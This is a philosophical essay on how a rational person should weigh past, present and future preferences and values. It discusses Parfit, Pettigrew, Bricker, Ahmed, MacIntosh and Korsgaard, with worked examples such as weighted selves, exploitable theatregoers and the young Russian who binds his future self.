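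Sobel also argues that people last through time, so it is not arbitrary for a person's reasons to respond to the concerns of every part of her life. Shemmer replies that this does not follow, since a person's birthday in ten years is hers, but she need not celebrate it today. He adds that the argument would imply, absurdly, that some past reasons still apply. He imagines having once wanted to dig a ditch to divert floods from a house that a hurricane has since destroyed. This example is less damaging than the poems, because he wanted the ditch only to protect the house, whereas Parfit could still write them.

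On the rival subjectivist view, a person's future desires matter only if they bear on something the person cares about now. Sharon Street, whom Shemmer discusses, holds that most of us do care about our future pain. She thinks that if we really managed to imagine a consistent person who didn't care about their future pain, we would stop believing that this person had a reason to avoid it.

Shemmer agrees that all reasons come from present concerns, but thinks people often misjudge how much they care about the future. In his example, twenty-year-old Ilya is about to take a two-week road trip and expects his friends to urge him to drive faster. He knows that under their influence he will underestimate how much his safety matters to him, so he decides in advance to treat future suffering as a weighty reason and not to abandon this policy merely because he feels like it at the time. Shemmer compares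 the policy to a constitution that only a two-thirds majority can amend, so that each vote for change counts three-quarters as much as it would under simple majority rule. Ilya likewise gives less weight to what he seems to want while his friends are shouting at him.

The two views differ on a man who expects to lose his intellectual interests and devote himself to making money. He doesn't think such a life is wrong, but he cannot now see its appeal. On Sobel's principle, he already has a reason to help his later self get rich. Shemmer thinks he has that reason only if he now cares about something the help would serve, such as his future happiness. Since most people care about their future happiness, he should usually save some money on either view.

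Sobel's principle would help a defender of S more, because it makes future desires count whether or not the agent cares about them. But Sobel admits that cases where present values conflict with future ones need more discussion, and he has no answer yet for desires that a person may or may not develop. So the principle is most plausible for changes of taste, and it does not give the young man a reason to serve ambitions he thinks contemptible.

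### Counting every part of a life

A defender of S could also accept that past desires count. Bricker bases a theory of prudence on this idea, but leaves open whether it is rational to be prudent. He imagines a man whose one passion has been to write a masterpiece and become famous after his death. Just as he finishes the book, the man falls fatally ill, and he calmly decides that he cares nothing for posthumous fame and would rather not publish. Bricker thinks that if someone had asked the man in his youth whether to leave the decision to this altered self, he would have said "definitely not!" His earlier desire was therefore unconditional, and a prudent decision has to take it into account.

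Bricker combines a person's preferences at different times by averaging the utility that the person gives to each possible life over the whole time he is alive in it. He doesn't use the total because it can favour prolonging a life that the person always thought not worth prolonging. Suppose a man of fifty has incurable cancer and can either die now or live through another year of deterioration. In every year of his life he gives the longer life a utility of 100 and the shorter one 101. The longer life has the higher total, 51 × 100 = 5,100 against 50 × 101 = 5,050, although he has always preferred the shorter one. The averages are 100 and 101, which agree with his preference.

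By this method the dying author should almost certainly publish, because he has been indifferent to fame for too little of his life to affect the average much. Bricker mentions another conception of prudence, which ignores past desires and implies that the author should not publish, but he does not argue against it. So although he shows that a temporally neutral theory can be worked out in detail, he gives anyone who rejects its conclusion about the author, or about Parfit's poems, no reason to accept it.

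The average also treats values and tastes alike. Bricker considers an old man who achieved all the goals of his youth and now looks back on them with disgust. Bricker thinks a theory of prudence must find a compromise between the two outlooks. A compromise seems fair if the old man merely no longer enjoys what he used to enjoy. But if he has concluded that his goals were worthless, he has changed his mind, and Parfit would deny that he can rationally give the two outlooks equal weight.

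Large changes in preferences raise a further problem. Bricker imagines a complacency pill that makes people satisfied with whatever happens to them. He judges each life by the preferences the person would have in it, so his theory appears to imply that people should take the pill. He suggests that someone who took it might not survive, because such a sharp break in preferences is close to death. But then an ordinary conversion might also be a partial death, which makes it less clear that the convert should average his preferences with those of the person he used to be.

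### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew proposes a more flexible rule. Each of a person's past, present and future selves gives a utility to every possible state of the world, and the person gives each self a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights add up to 1. If *Uᵢ* stands for the utilities of self *i*, and *wᵢ* for that self's weight, then

overall utility of *s* = the sum, over every self *i*, of *wᵢ* × *Uᵢ*(*s*).

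The person then chooses the act with the highest expected overall utility, using only her present credences. Pettigrew averages the utilities because he thinks her other selves could complain of unfairness if she used only her present ones.

Suppose a forty-year-old teacher has six months' leave. At twenty she longed to be a poet. She still admires poetry as much as ever, but she would now rather restore an old boat, and she expects that at sixty she will be slightly gladder to have restored the boat than to have written poetry.

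| | Self at twenty | Self at forty | Self at sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write poems | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Restore the boat | 0 | 6 | 5 |

What she should do depends on how she weights the three selves.

| Weights at twenty, forty and sixty | Poems | Boat | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | Boat |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | Boat |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | Either |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5.3 | 3.7 | Poems |

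If she divides the remaining weight equally between her selves at forty and sixty, she should write poems whenever her self at twenty gets a weight above 0.2. Parfit's argument about values doesn't rule out any of these weightings, because she has not changed her mind about poetry. Someone who thinks past desires are irrelevant would start from the top row, and someone who insists on strict neutrality would choose the bottom row.

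These results assume that a utility of 10 at twenty represents the same degree of concern as a utility of 10 at forty. But a utility function represents a person's preferences equally well if we multiply all its values by the same positive number. If we record the utilities of the self at twenty as 2 and 0 instead of 10 and 0, her preferences are the same, but equal weights now give 2.7 for the poems and 3.7 for the boat, which reverses the choice. Giving every self equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until we have a common unit for their utilities.

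One way to fix a unit is to give each self's best option 1 and its worst option 0, which Pettigrew calls the Zero-One Rule. In the example, this makes a longing at twenty count no more than a slight preference at sixty. Bricker assumes that comparisons between times make sense. His theory also needs comparisons between the different people one might have become, which he thinks are no more doubtful. According to Pettigrew, Briggs has argued that utilities cannot be compared even between the selves of a single person. The teacher may remember weeping over a rejected poem and be sure she would not weep over a boat. That gives her some basis for comparing the two desires, but not enough to tell a weight of 0.15 from one of 0.25.

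Pettigrew also discusses Hild's objection that the result can depend on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. Suppose a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. If he adopts her, his preferences will shift to suit her before he finds out which she is, so that he assigns a utility of 6 to having a child of her kind and −10 to having a child of the other kind. If he describes the outcome only as "becoming her parent", his later self values it at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2. If he treats becoming an introvert's parent and becoming an extrovert's parent as separate outcomes, his later self assigns a utility of 6 to whichever one occurs.

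(Pettigrew's 2018 draft has a similar example in which adoption is worth 2 on the coarser description and 0 on the finer one. But it gives a positive probability to the child's being an introvert when her father has become certain that she is an extrovert. With consistent probabilities, adoption is worth 2 on both descriptions.)

Pettigrew answers Hild by requiring the chooser to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of his selves will ever care about. This removes the ambiguity in principle, but few people know in such detail what they will care about in twenty years.

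### What a person owes to her past selves

The teacher still needs a reason to give any weight to her twenty-year-old self. Pettigrew finds one in cases where past selves made sacrifices. In his example, Blandine spent years preparing to be a musician. She practised her instruments instead of seeing her friends, and worked hard at school so that she could support herself while she played. Two weeks ago she suddenly lost interest in music and became committed to particle physics. Now, on the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics, a place she would not have won without those sacrifices.

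Pettigrew compares Blandine with Roshni, whose grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her poetry, music and mathematics. The grandmother has died, and Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university. If she goes because her grandmother would have wanted it, nobody would think she had a bad reason. Pettigrew concludes that Blandine may also give some weight to the wishes of the past selves who worked for her. He then defends a stronger Beneficiary Principle, under which a person who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves *must* give their preferences some weight.

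The obvious difference is that Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish, whereas Blandine gave up hers. Pettigrew replies that we can think of a person as a group of her selves at different times. On that view, no past self abandoned music, because each still wanted it when she ceased to exist. He adds that the difference may seem important only because we assume that Blandine's present opinions already include whatever was wise in her old ones. He rejects that explanation because it treats her values as opinions about an objective truth.

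This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks that the same person made the sacrifices and received the benefits. If I promise myself to run every morning, I can release myself from the promise, and it seems Blandine could do the same. Robert Nozick also argued, against similar principles about public goods, that people cannot put others in their debt by giving them benefits they did not ask for. These objections count much more against an obligation than against a permission. Blandine could reasonably join the band for a year out of respect for all that practice, or go straight to the university.

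Blandine's reason would be weaker if she had come to think that music was a waste of a life. She would then be honouring a project she considered a mistake, as Roshni would be if her grandmother had wanted her to join a cult. Pettigrew says only that Blandine no longer values the emotional side of life, which could be either a change of mind or a change of interest.

### Converts on their deathbeds

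In a case that Pettigrew attributes to Parfit and James Griffin, a lifelong atheist called Bill is dying and feels drawn to call a priest. Many people think he should not. If calling the priest would fulfil what he now wants, it seems that the reason against it must come from his past values.

Pettigrew disagrees, because he thinks Bill still has his atheist values. Bill values both comfort and the integrity of living by his convictions, and cares more about integrity. A surge of terror at the thought of not existing keeps him from acting on these values. He is like someone who knows that a plane is very unlikely to crash but is so anxious that he takes a long route by land. Bill's present values therefore give him a reason not to call the priest, and we need not appeal to his past ones.

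Brenda, another atheist, visits the Vatican because she loves art. Michelangelo's *Pietà* moves her so deeply that she goes back every day to see it, and she comes to believe in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks this is at least permissible, because she really has changed and is not giving in to temptation.

Pettigrew's account explains why most people judge the two cases differently, but it assumes that Bill is merely tempted, which could be wrong. Fear sometimes makes people take seriously a question they have avoided all their lives. Bill might also start to value comfort above integrity for his last few hours, without the inner tension that Pettigrew regards as the mark of temptation. Calling the priest would then fit his present values, and anyone who still thought he should not do so would have to explain why his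 earlier values mattered.

### Telling a changed value from a changed taste

Even with less serious changes, it can be hard to tell whether someone has changed his mind or only his desires. The man who worked to preserve Venice can ignore his former desires if he has decided that old buildings do not matter, but if he has only lost interest, his fifty years of caring may still give him some reason to keep paying. The young man should prepare to have less energy for danger, as for any other change of taste, but by Parfit's argument, he should give less weight to a future admiration for status that he now thinks misguided.

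To tell whether losing a desire involves a change of mind, it is more useful to ask what one thinks of people who still have the desire. Asking whether the desire is conditional on its own persistence doesn't settle the question, because Parfit can lose his unconditional desire for the stranger on the train to succeed without changing his mind about anything. Someone who has merely stopped wanting to write can admire a friend who publishes her first poems at fifty. Someone who has turned against the Venice fund will think his former colleagues are wasting their money. The young man cannot yet ask himself this about the change he expects, but he can ask his older relatives whether they think they were wrong at twenty-five or just got tired.

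Their answers may be unreliable. Shemmer argues that people often mistake what they merely desire for what they value, because this eases the tension between what they feel like doing and what they think best. Fear, anger, social pressure and temptation can all lead to this mistake. His examples concern momentary pressures, but something similar could happen over years. A man who is sick of committee meetings about Venice may persuade himself that the city was never worth saving. He has some reason to be suspicious of his new view if he was bored before he accepted the arguments for it, especially if he had heard the same arguments years before and thought them weak. People can also make the opposite mistake. A musician may tell her band that she has lost interest, and half believe it, because she does not want to admit that she now finds their songs trite.

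A person who is unsure can take her doubt into account. Suppose the teacher on leave cannot tell whether she has merely stopped wanting to write poems or has come to think the kind she wrote pointless. She would give her self at twenty a weight of 0.3 if only her taste has changed and no weight if she has changed her mind, and she would divide the rest equally between her other two selves. If her credence that she has changed her mind is *c*, the expected weight of her self at twenty is 0.3 × (1 − *c*). She should write the poems only if this is above 0.2, which means *c* must be below one-third. If she thinks the two explanations equally likely, she should restore the boat.

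## Acting on present values when later ones will undo the plan

The teacher on leave makes one decision, but someone who always gives priority to his present values makes many, based on different values at different ages. Some of these decisions may undo others.

Suppose the young man with the petition acts on his present values at twenty-five, becomes a solicitor, and acts on his new values at forty-five. He has the same sum to give away at each age. At twenty-five he can give it to a campaign to abolish inherited wealth, and at forty-five to a campaign to protect it. At either age he could instead give it to the local hospital, which he admires all his life. A gift to a campaign is worth 3 by the values he holds when he makes it and −3 by those he holds at the other age. A gift to the hospital is worth 2 by both. In the table, the first number in each pair is the total by the young man's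 values and the second is the total by the solicitor's.

| | Solicitor funds his campaign | Solicitor funds the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Young man funds his campaign | 0, 0 | 5, −1 |
| Young man funds the hospital | −1, 5 | 4, 4 |

The young man does better by his own values if he funds his campaign, whatever the solicitor later does, because the campaign adds 3 and the hospital would add 2. The same is true of the solicitor, who can no longer change what the young man did. So each funds his own campaign and the total is 0 by both sets of values, although two gifts to the hospital would have totaled 4 by both. Two people in this position might cooperate if they expected to meet again and feared retaliation, but the young man will not be there to retaliate against the solicitor.

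The result depends on how much priority each self gives to his own values. If each multiplies the other's values by a weight *w*, a gift to his own campaign is worth 3 − 3*w* and a gift to the hospital is worth 2 + 2*w*. The hospital gift is worth more whenever *w* is above 0.2. Someone who gives the values he rejects a quarter of the weight of his own still gives priority to his present values, but he chooses the hospital. The two selves make canceling gifts to opposing campaigns only if they give each other's values very little weight, as a man who finds the other values contemptible probably would.

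### Theories that defeat themselves over time

In Part One of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls conflicts of this kind Intertemporal Dilemmas. He gives a trivial example that he says is true of him. At any given moment he achieves most if he wastes no energy on being tidy, but because he is never tidy, he achieves less at every time. A defender of the Self-interest Theory (S) can argue that the Present-aim Theory (P) fails here by its own standard, since a person who followed S would achieve more of the aims he had at each time.

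Parfit replies that P is a theory about what a person has reason to do at each time, and that someone who follows it does the best he can at that time. At twenty-five, the young man controlled only one gift, and by his own values he could not have used it better. A defender of S also cannot easily make this objection, because S has a similar defect between people. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if neither had done so. If this does not refute S, because S is a theory about individuals, not groups, then the cancelled gifts do not refute P either.

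This reply protects P only against defenders of S. Someone who thinks a theory of rationality should work across times and across people can reject both P and S. Parfit takes the defect seriously when he finds it in ordinary morality. He imagines two parents who cannot communicate. Each can save his own child from some harm or save the other's child from a slightly greater one. If each puts his own child first, as most people think he should, both children suffer the greater harm. Parfit concludes that we ought to revise the common view of what parents owe their children.

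A life may be more like a group that needs a common code, or more like a series of people who each decide for themselves. Parfit remarks that if people were choosing which code to teach in schools, then according to S itself, they should vote for some form of morality. If the young man and the solicitor could vote on a policy for their whole life, both would choose the hospital. But they never meet, and each can decide only about his own gift. The loss gives both of them a reason to want a way to coordinate, but it does not show that either used his own gift badly.

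If there is a truth about whether people should inherit wealth, one of the two selves is mistaken. Parfit notes that theories which give everyone common aims do not produce dilemmas between people. Similarly, a theory that told both selves to promote what is really valuable would not produce a dilemma between them. But each would still have to rely on his own opinion of what is valuable, so they would probably make the same two gifts.

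### Two theatre tickets

Economists and decision theorists call a related problem exploitability. A person is exploitable if he could make a series of choices, each acceptable when he makes it, that leaves him worse off than another series he could have chosen.

Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers *Hamilton* in the morning and *In the Heights* by the afternoon, and whose friend has spare tickets for both musicals that evening. Pettigrew mentions no prices, but suppose that each time this person would pay slightly more than £5 to see the one he prefers. In the morning the friend offers him *In the Heights* for nothing or *Hamilton* for £5, and he buys *Hamilton*. In the afternoon she offers to swap it for *In the Heights* for another £5, and he pays again. He has now paid £10 for a ticket he could have had for nothing in the morning.

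This differs from the better-known *money pump*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* illustrates with Alex. He prefers a type A computer to a type B, a type B to a type C, and a type C to a type A, and he will pay a dollar for each exchange. He starts with a type C and $100. After three exchanges he has a type C and $97, and he is willing to make the same trades again. Alex's preferences are cyclic even at a single moment, whereas the theatregoer's are consistent both in the morning and in the afternoon. The theatregoer stops losing money once he stops changing his mind.

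Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, uses exploitability to attack another of Parfit's claims, that a person may rationally care less about his further future. Parfit's reason is that psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, weaken over time, so a person has less in common with his distant future self. Ahmed objects that some of these connections fade much faster than others. Suppose Alice loses half of her remaining present memories and a fifth of her remaining present character traits each day, and that both matter equally to her concern for her future. The memories soon disappear, and after that she loses her connections more slowly. Today, she values a benefit in two days at 68 per cent of the same benefit tomorrow, but a benefit in three days at 72 per cent of the same benefit in two days.

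So Alice becomes less willing to wait from one date to a later one as the two dates approach. Ahmed uses exaggerated figures to show how this can harm her. On Monday she values a unit of well-being on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she values it at only 0.2.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice expects at first | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
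| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

On Monday the agent gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday, because she values those 30 as much as 24 on Wednesday. On Tuesday she gives up 40 units on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday, because she now values those 40 only as much as 8 on Wednesday. The two trades leave her 10 units worse off on each day. Ahmed thinks this gives us a reason to call her attitude to time irrational.

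His argument assumes that Alice is equally patient at all times. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires this, because on the day her first child is born she may be more strongly connected to her self of the next day than she is on an ordinary day. But he accepts that someone whose days were all alike could discount in the way Parfit allows and still be exploitable.

Pettigrew then shows that the problem also affects people who use his own method, the weighted average of selves, if they always give the most weight to the current self. His example is Aneri, who has just started training as a police officer. She still values autonomy, so she prefers a future in which she has some autonomy at work. Once the job has changed her values, she will prefer a future with less. A trader who knew this could sell her the first future and later charge her to exchange it for the second. The priority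 that Parfit defends creates the same problem, because a person's present values at forty-five differ from those he had at twenty-five.

She could avoid this by giving each of her selves a fixed weight for her whole life. Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to do this is to weight them all equally. But he thinks her decisions would then feel alien to her, because she would be acting largely for selves who share few of her memories or values.

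### Whether an exploitable person is irrational

Pettigrew concludes that changing preferences make people exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational. One reason is that hardly anyone will meet a friend who offers exactly those two tickets at those times. If the theatregoer does meet her, he will do badly, as people do when they lose a sensible bet.

This is less reassuring when a person can foresee that his values will change. Someone may pay for a tattoo at twenty and pay to have it removed at forty, even with no cunning friend involved. But he had the tattoo for twenty years and may have liked it for most of them, whereas the theatregoer got nothing for his first £5 because he gave up the ticket before the show. Many reversals in ordinary life are more like the tattoo, so they are not pure losses even when they are predictable.

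Pettigrew's other reason is that no alternative preferences would have served the theatregoer better in every situation. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have saved £10. But he would also have chosen *In the Heights* if the friend had come only in the morning and offered a free choice, and that is the worse choice by the preferences he actually had that morning.

Pettigrew contrasts this with incoherent beliefs. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet will pay £9 for a bet that returns £10 if Andi is under five feet. For £4, they will also sell a bet on which they must pay £10 if Andi is under six feet. They are immediately £5 down and cannot recover it, because whenever they win the first bet they have to pay out on the second. Pettigrew admits that no other credences would beat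 these on every possible bet, but he draws on results by Mark Schervish and others to argue that some would do better on average over all the bets the person might face, whatever Andi's height. The calculation needs a fixed measure of how good each payout is, which a person whose preferences change does not have.

This is a good defence of the theatregoer's preferences, but a weaker one of his two purchases. Both in the morning and in the afternoon, he would rather see *In the Heights* for free than for £10, just as the young man and the solicitor both prefer a total of 4 to a total of 0. Even if there is nothing wrong with his preferences at either time, he may be foolish to pay for a ticket he knows he will hand back.

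### Foreseeing the switch

If the theatregoer can predict his change of mind, he can avoid the loss without changing his preferences. He sees in the morning that he will spend the evening at *In the Heights* whichever ticket he takes, because he would exchange a *Hamilton* ticket. So he takes the free ticket, although he still prefers to see *Hamilton*, because buying a ticket for it would not lead to his seeing it.

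Ahmed claims that Alice would accept both trades even if she foresaw them. He is right if the second offer will come on Tuesday whatever she does on Monday. If she refuses the first trade, she will still accept the second, and will end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. At Monday's rate this is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86. If she accepts both trades, she will have 50 units on each day, worth 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90, so she accepts the first trade knowing what will follow. But if the second offer will come only if she has accepted the first, foresight helps her, because she can refuse the first and keep 60 units on each day, worth 60 + 0.8 × 60 = 108.

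The young man is in the worse of these two positions, because the solicitor will have money to give away whatever the young man does. If the young man foresees that the solicitor will fund the campaign to protect inheritance, he expects a total of 0 from funding his own campaign and −1 from funding the hospital. So he funds his campaign, and the two gifts cancel out, as they would have if he had foreseen nothing.

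MacIntosh recommends treating a future value one does not share as a force of nature to plan around. In his example, a person prefers a high-commitment career to a medium-commitment one, and either to a series of temporary jobs. She does not want children, but she foresees that she will, and that having them will probably ruin a high-commitment career. Suppose the high-commitment career is worth 10 to her, the medium one 7 and the temporary jobs 1, and she will end up in temporary jobs if the high-commitment career fails. If the chance of failure is *r*, the high-commitment career has an expected value of 10 − 9*r*, so she should train for the medium one if *r* is above one-third. She does not defer to her later wish for children, because it affects her choice just as a predicted job shortage would.

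She might resolve to keep to her first plan. Such resolutions face a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will get the money before the afternoon and need not drink anything. But you can see that you will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes, so it is hard to form the intention. Similarly, the young man may want to resolve that both his gifts will go to the hospital, but he can see that after the first gift, breaking the resolution will serve the solicitor's values better than keeping it.

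Some philosophers think it can be rational to carry out such a resolution. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that a person should follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning, even when another act is better at the time of decision. But his theory takes a person's goals as fixed. If the solicitor judged the plan by the values he had at twenty-five, he would have to spend both sums on abolishing inheritance, a cause he now rejects. The hospital is the best plan only if he judges from a standpoint that takes account of both sets of values, and the theory gives him no reason to adopt such a standpoint.

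Although a resolution cannot hold the solicitor to the plan, a legal arrangement could give him a reason to follow it. The young man could place his gift in a trust for twenty years and instruct the trustees to pay it to the hospital if the solicitor also gives to the hospital, and otherwise to the campaign against inheritance. By the solicitor's own values, giving to the hospital would then be worth 2 + 2 = 4 and giving to his own campaign 3 − 3 = 0, so he would choose the hospital. If the money does not lose value in the trust, both selves get 4, and neither acts against the values he holds at the time.

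### The young Russian

This trust leaves the solicitor free to spend his own money as he likes. Parfit's Nineteenth Century Russian tries to take the later decision away. In several years he will inherit vast estates, and as a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, asks her to revoke the document, and says he releases her from her promise.

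A person to whom we have promised something can normally release us. Parfit allows for exceptions when something clouds that person's judgement, as when a smoker who has made you promise not to give him cigarettes begs you for one. He also considers a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The middle-aged Russian is of sound mind, so it seems that his wife should regard herself as free of her promise. Parfit thinks she can reasonably regard herself as bound if she believes that, in a sense, she made her promise to someone else. On that view, the young man she loved has gone and, as with a promise to the dead, nobody is left who could release her.

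Parfit accepts that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins. He explains the wife's loyalty, but that does not settle whether her husband was right to sign. His explanation makes the signing harder to justify, because if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has given away an inheritance that will belong mostly to somebody else. The young man needs a justification that would hold against another person. He has one if he believes that the land belongs by right to those who work it, since no landlord, present or future, would then have a claim to keep it.

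Christine Korsgaard rejects successive selves as an account of how people act. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a reply to Parfit, she argues that a person has practical reasons to regard himself as one agent, whatever the metaphysical facts are. He has only one body to act with, so he has to settle conflicts among his wishes. Most of what he does also takes time, and someone who begins a career or a marriage already thinks of the person who will continue it as himself. His present actions would make little sense otherwise. On this view, identifying with one's future is part of being an agent now. Korsgaard returns to the Russian in *Self-Constitution* (2009), where she argues that he fails to unify himself and so fails to be someone others can relate to. Whatever his wife does about the document, she has to side with one part of his life against the other.

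Korsgaard's objection is strong against a man whose ideals require decades of work. If the young Russian hoped to found schools on the estates and run them himself, he would need his older self's help, and he could hardly get it by treating that self as an enemy. The objection is weaker against a single transfer of land, because the document takes effect without the older self's help. The young man can also identify with his future self and still think that self will be wrong. His fear of becoming a selfish landlord makes most sense if the landlord will be him. Korsgaard's view therefore counts more heavily against his asking his wife to think of him as dead than against his signing the document.

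### What the priority implies about binding

If a rational agent gives priority to the values he now accepts, the Russian may certainly sign. Whether he *must* depends on how much weight he gives to the values he rejects. Suppose the young man with two gifts could commit the solicitor's money as well as his own, and let *w* be the weight he gives to the solicitor's values. Spending both sums on his own campaign would be worth 6 − 6*w*, and spending both on the hospital would be worth 4 + 4*w*. If he gave the solicitor's values no weight, he would commit both gifts to his campaign, leaving the solicitor with −6. If he gave them any weight above 0.2, he would commit both to the hospital. Parfit's argument is compatible with either policy.

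The Russian should also consider that he may be wrong. Suppose giving the land away is worth 10 if his ideals are right and −10 if they are mistaken, compared with keeping it. He thinks there is an even chance that he will lose his ideals, and the strain on his marriage makes the whole arrangement cost 2. The document makes a difference only if he does lose them, since otherwise he will give the land away anyway. Let *p* be his present credence that his ideals are mistaken, given that he will later reject them. The expected value of binding himself is then

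0.5 × (10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*) − 2 = 3 − 10*p*.

He should bind himself only if *p* is below 0.3. If *p* is 0.4, he still thinks his ideals are probably right even if he comes to reject them, but he should leave the decision open. Since he expects his later self to be corrupted, he presumably sets *p* much lower. A man who expected to learn something from managing the estates would set it higher.

Signing could also violate his present values. He might believe that people should decide at each age what to do with their property, or that it is wrong to make his wife guard him against himself. If he has no such belief, Parfit's conclusion gives him no reason not to bind himself. But it also permits the middle-aged man to try to undo the commitment, because he too is acting on the values he accepts at the time. The wife has to decide by her own values which of them to help.

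### Whether a rational agent would face such conflicts

MacIntosh argues that a fully rational agent's desires would not normally change in a way that made her undo her own plans, because a desire gives her a reason to keep it if keeping it makes its fulfilment more likely. The Russian's desire to give land to the peasants will usually lead him to do so, and he cannot rationally drop that desire merely because he would be more comfortable without it.

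He allows several kinds of change in desire. A person may come to want new means to an old end. For example, someone who wants to be in Montreal on Monday may form a desire to board a plane. She may also acquire a new end when she can do nothing more for the old one. In one of his examples, a collector of peaches becomes free to want to be a philosopher once peaches are extinct. Neither change leads her to work against a plan that her earlier desire still supports.

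The exception is a desire that a person can best fulfil by giving it up. MacIntosh imagines a prisoner who cares only about a shorter sentence. Others will help him get one only if he comes to care more about keeping agreements. He should therefore acquire that preference, although it may later lead him to keep an agreement when breaking it would shorten his sentence. His old and new desires conflict, but MacIntosh denies that he is therefore required to act in conflicting ways. He should act on the old desire until he has reason to replace it, and on the new one afterwards.

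MacIntosh also considers values that change through biological maturation, which is closer to what the young man expects. Such a change is not irrational, because the person cannot prevent it. On this account, a value can justify an act only while someone holds it, so neither the young man nor the solicitor has to act on both sets of values at once. But they fund opposing campaigns and end up with nothing, unless one of them finds an arrangement like the trust.

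MacIntosh's account fits mere desires better than values. Suppose a man who values personal honour above everything comes to see that it is not worth killing for. If he gives up the value, he will be less likely to defend his honour, so by MacIntosh's test he should have kept it. But he has found a mistake in his judgement, and it would be irrational to go on valuing honour so highly just because doing so would make him more likely to defend it. Rational people can therefore come to oppose their earlier projects more often than MacIntosh's account suggests.

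The Russian's ideals may fade without a rational reason, perhaps because he grows used to being rich. MacIntosh suggests in a footnote that a person whose values have changed non-rationally may still be required to act on the last values he held rationally, but he leaves the question open. If this is correct, the Russian has a reason in middle age to let the document stand, even though he no longer wants to.
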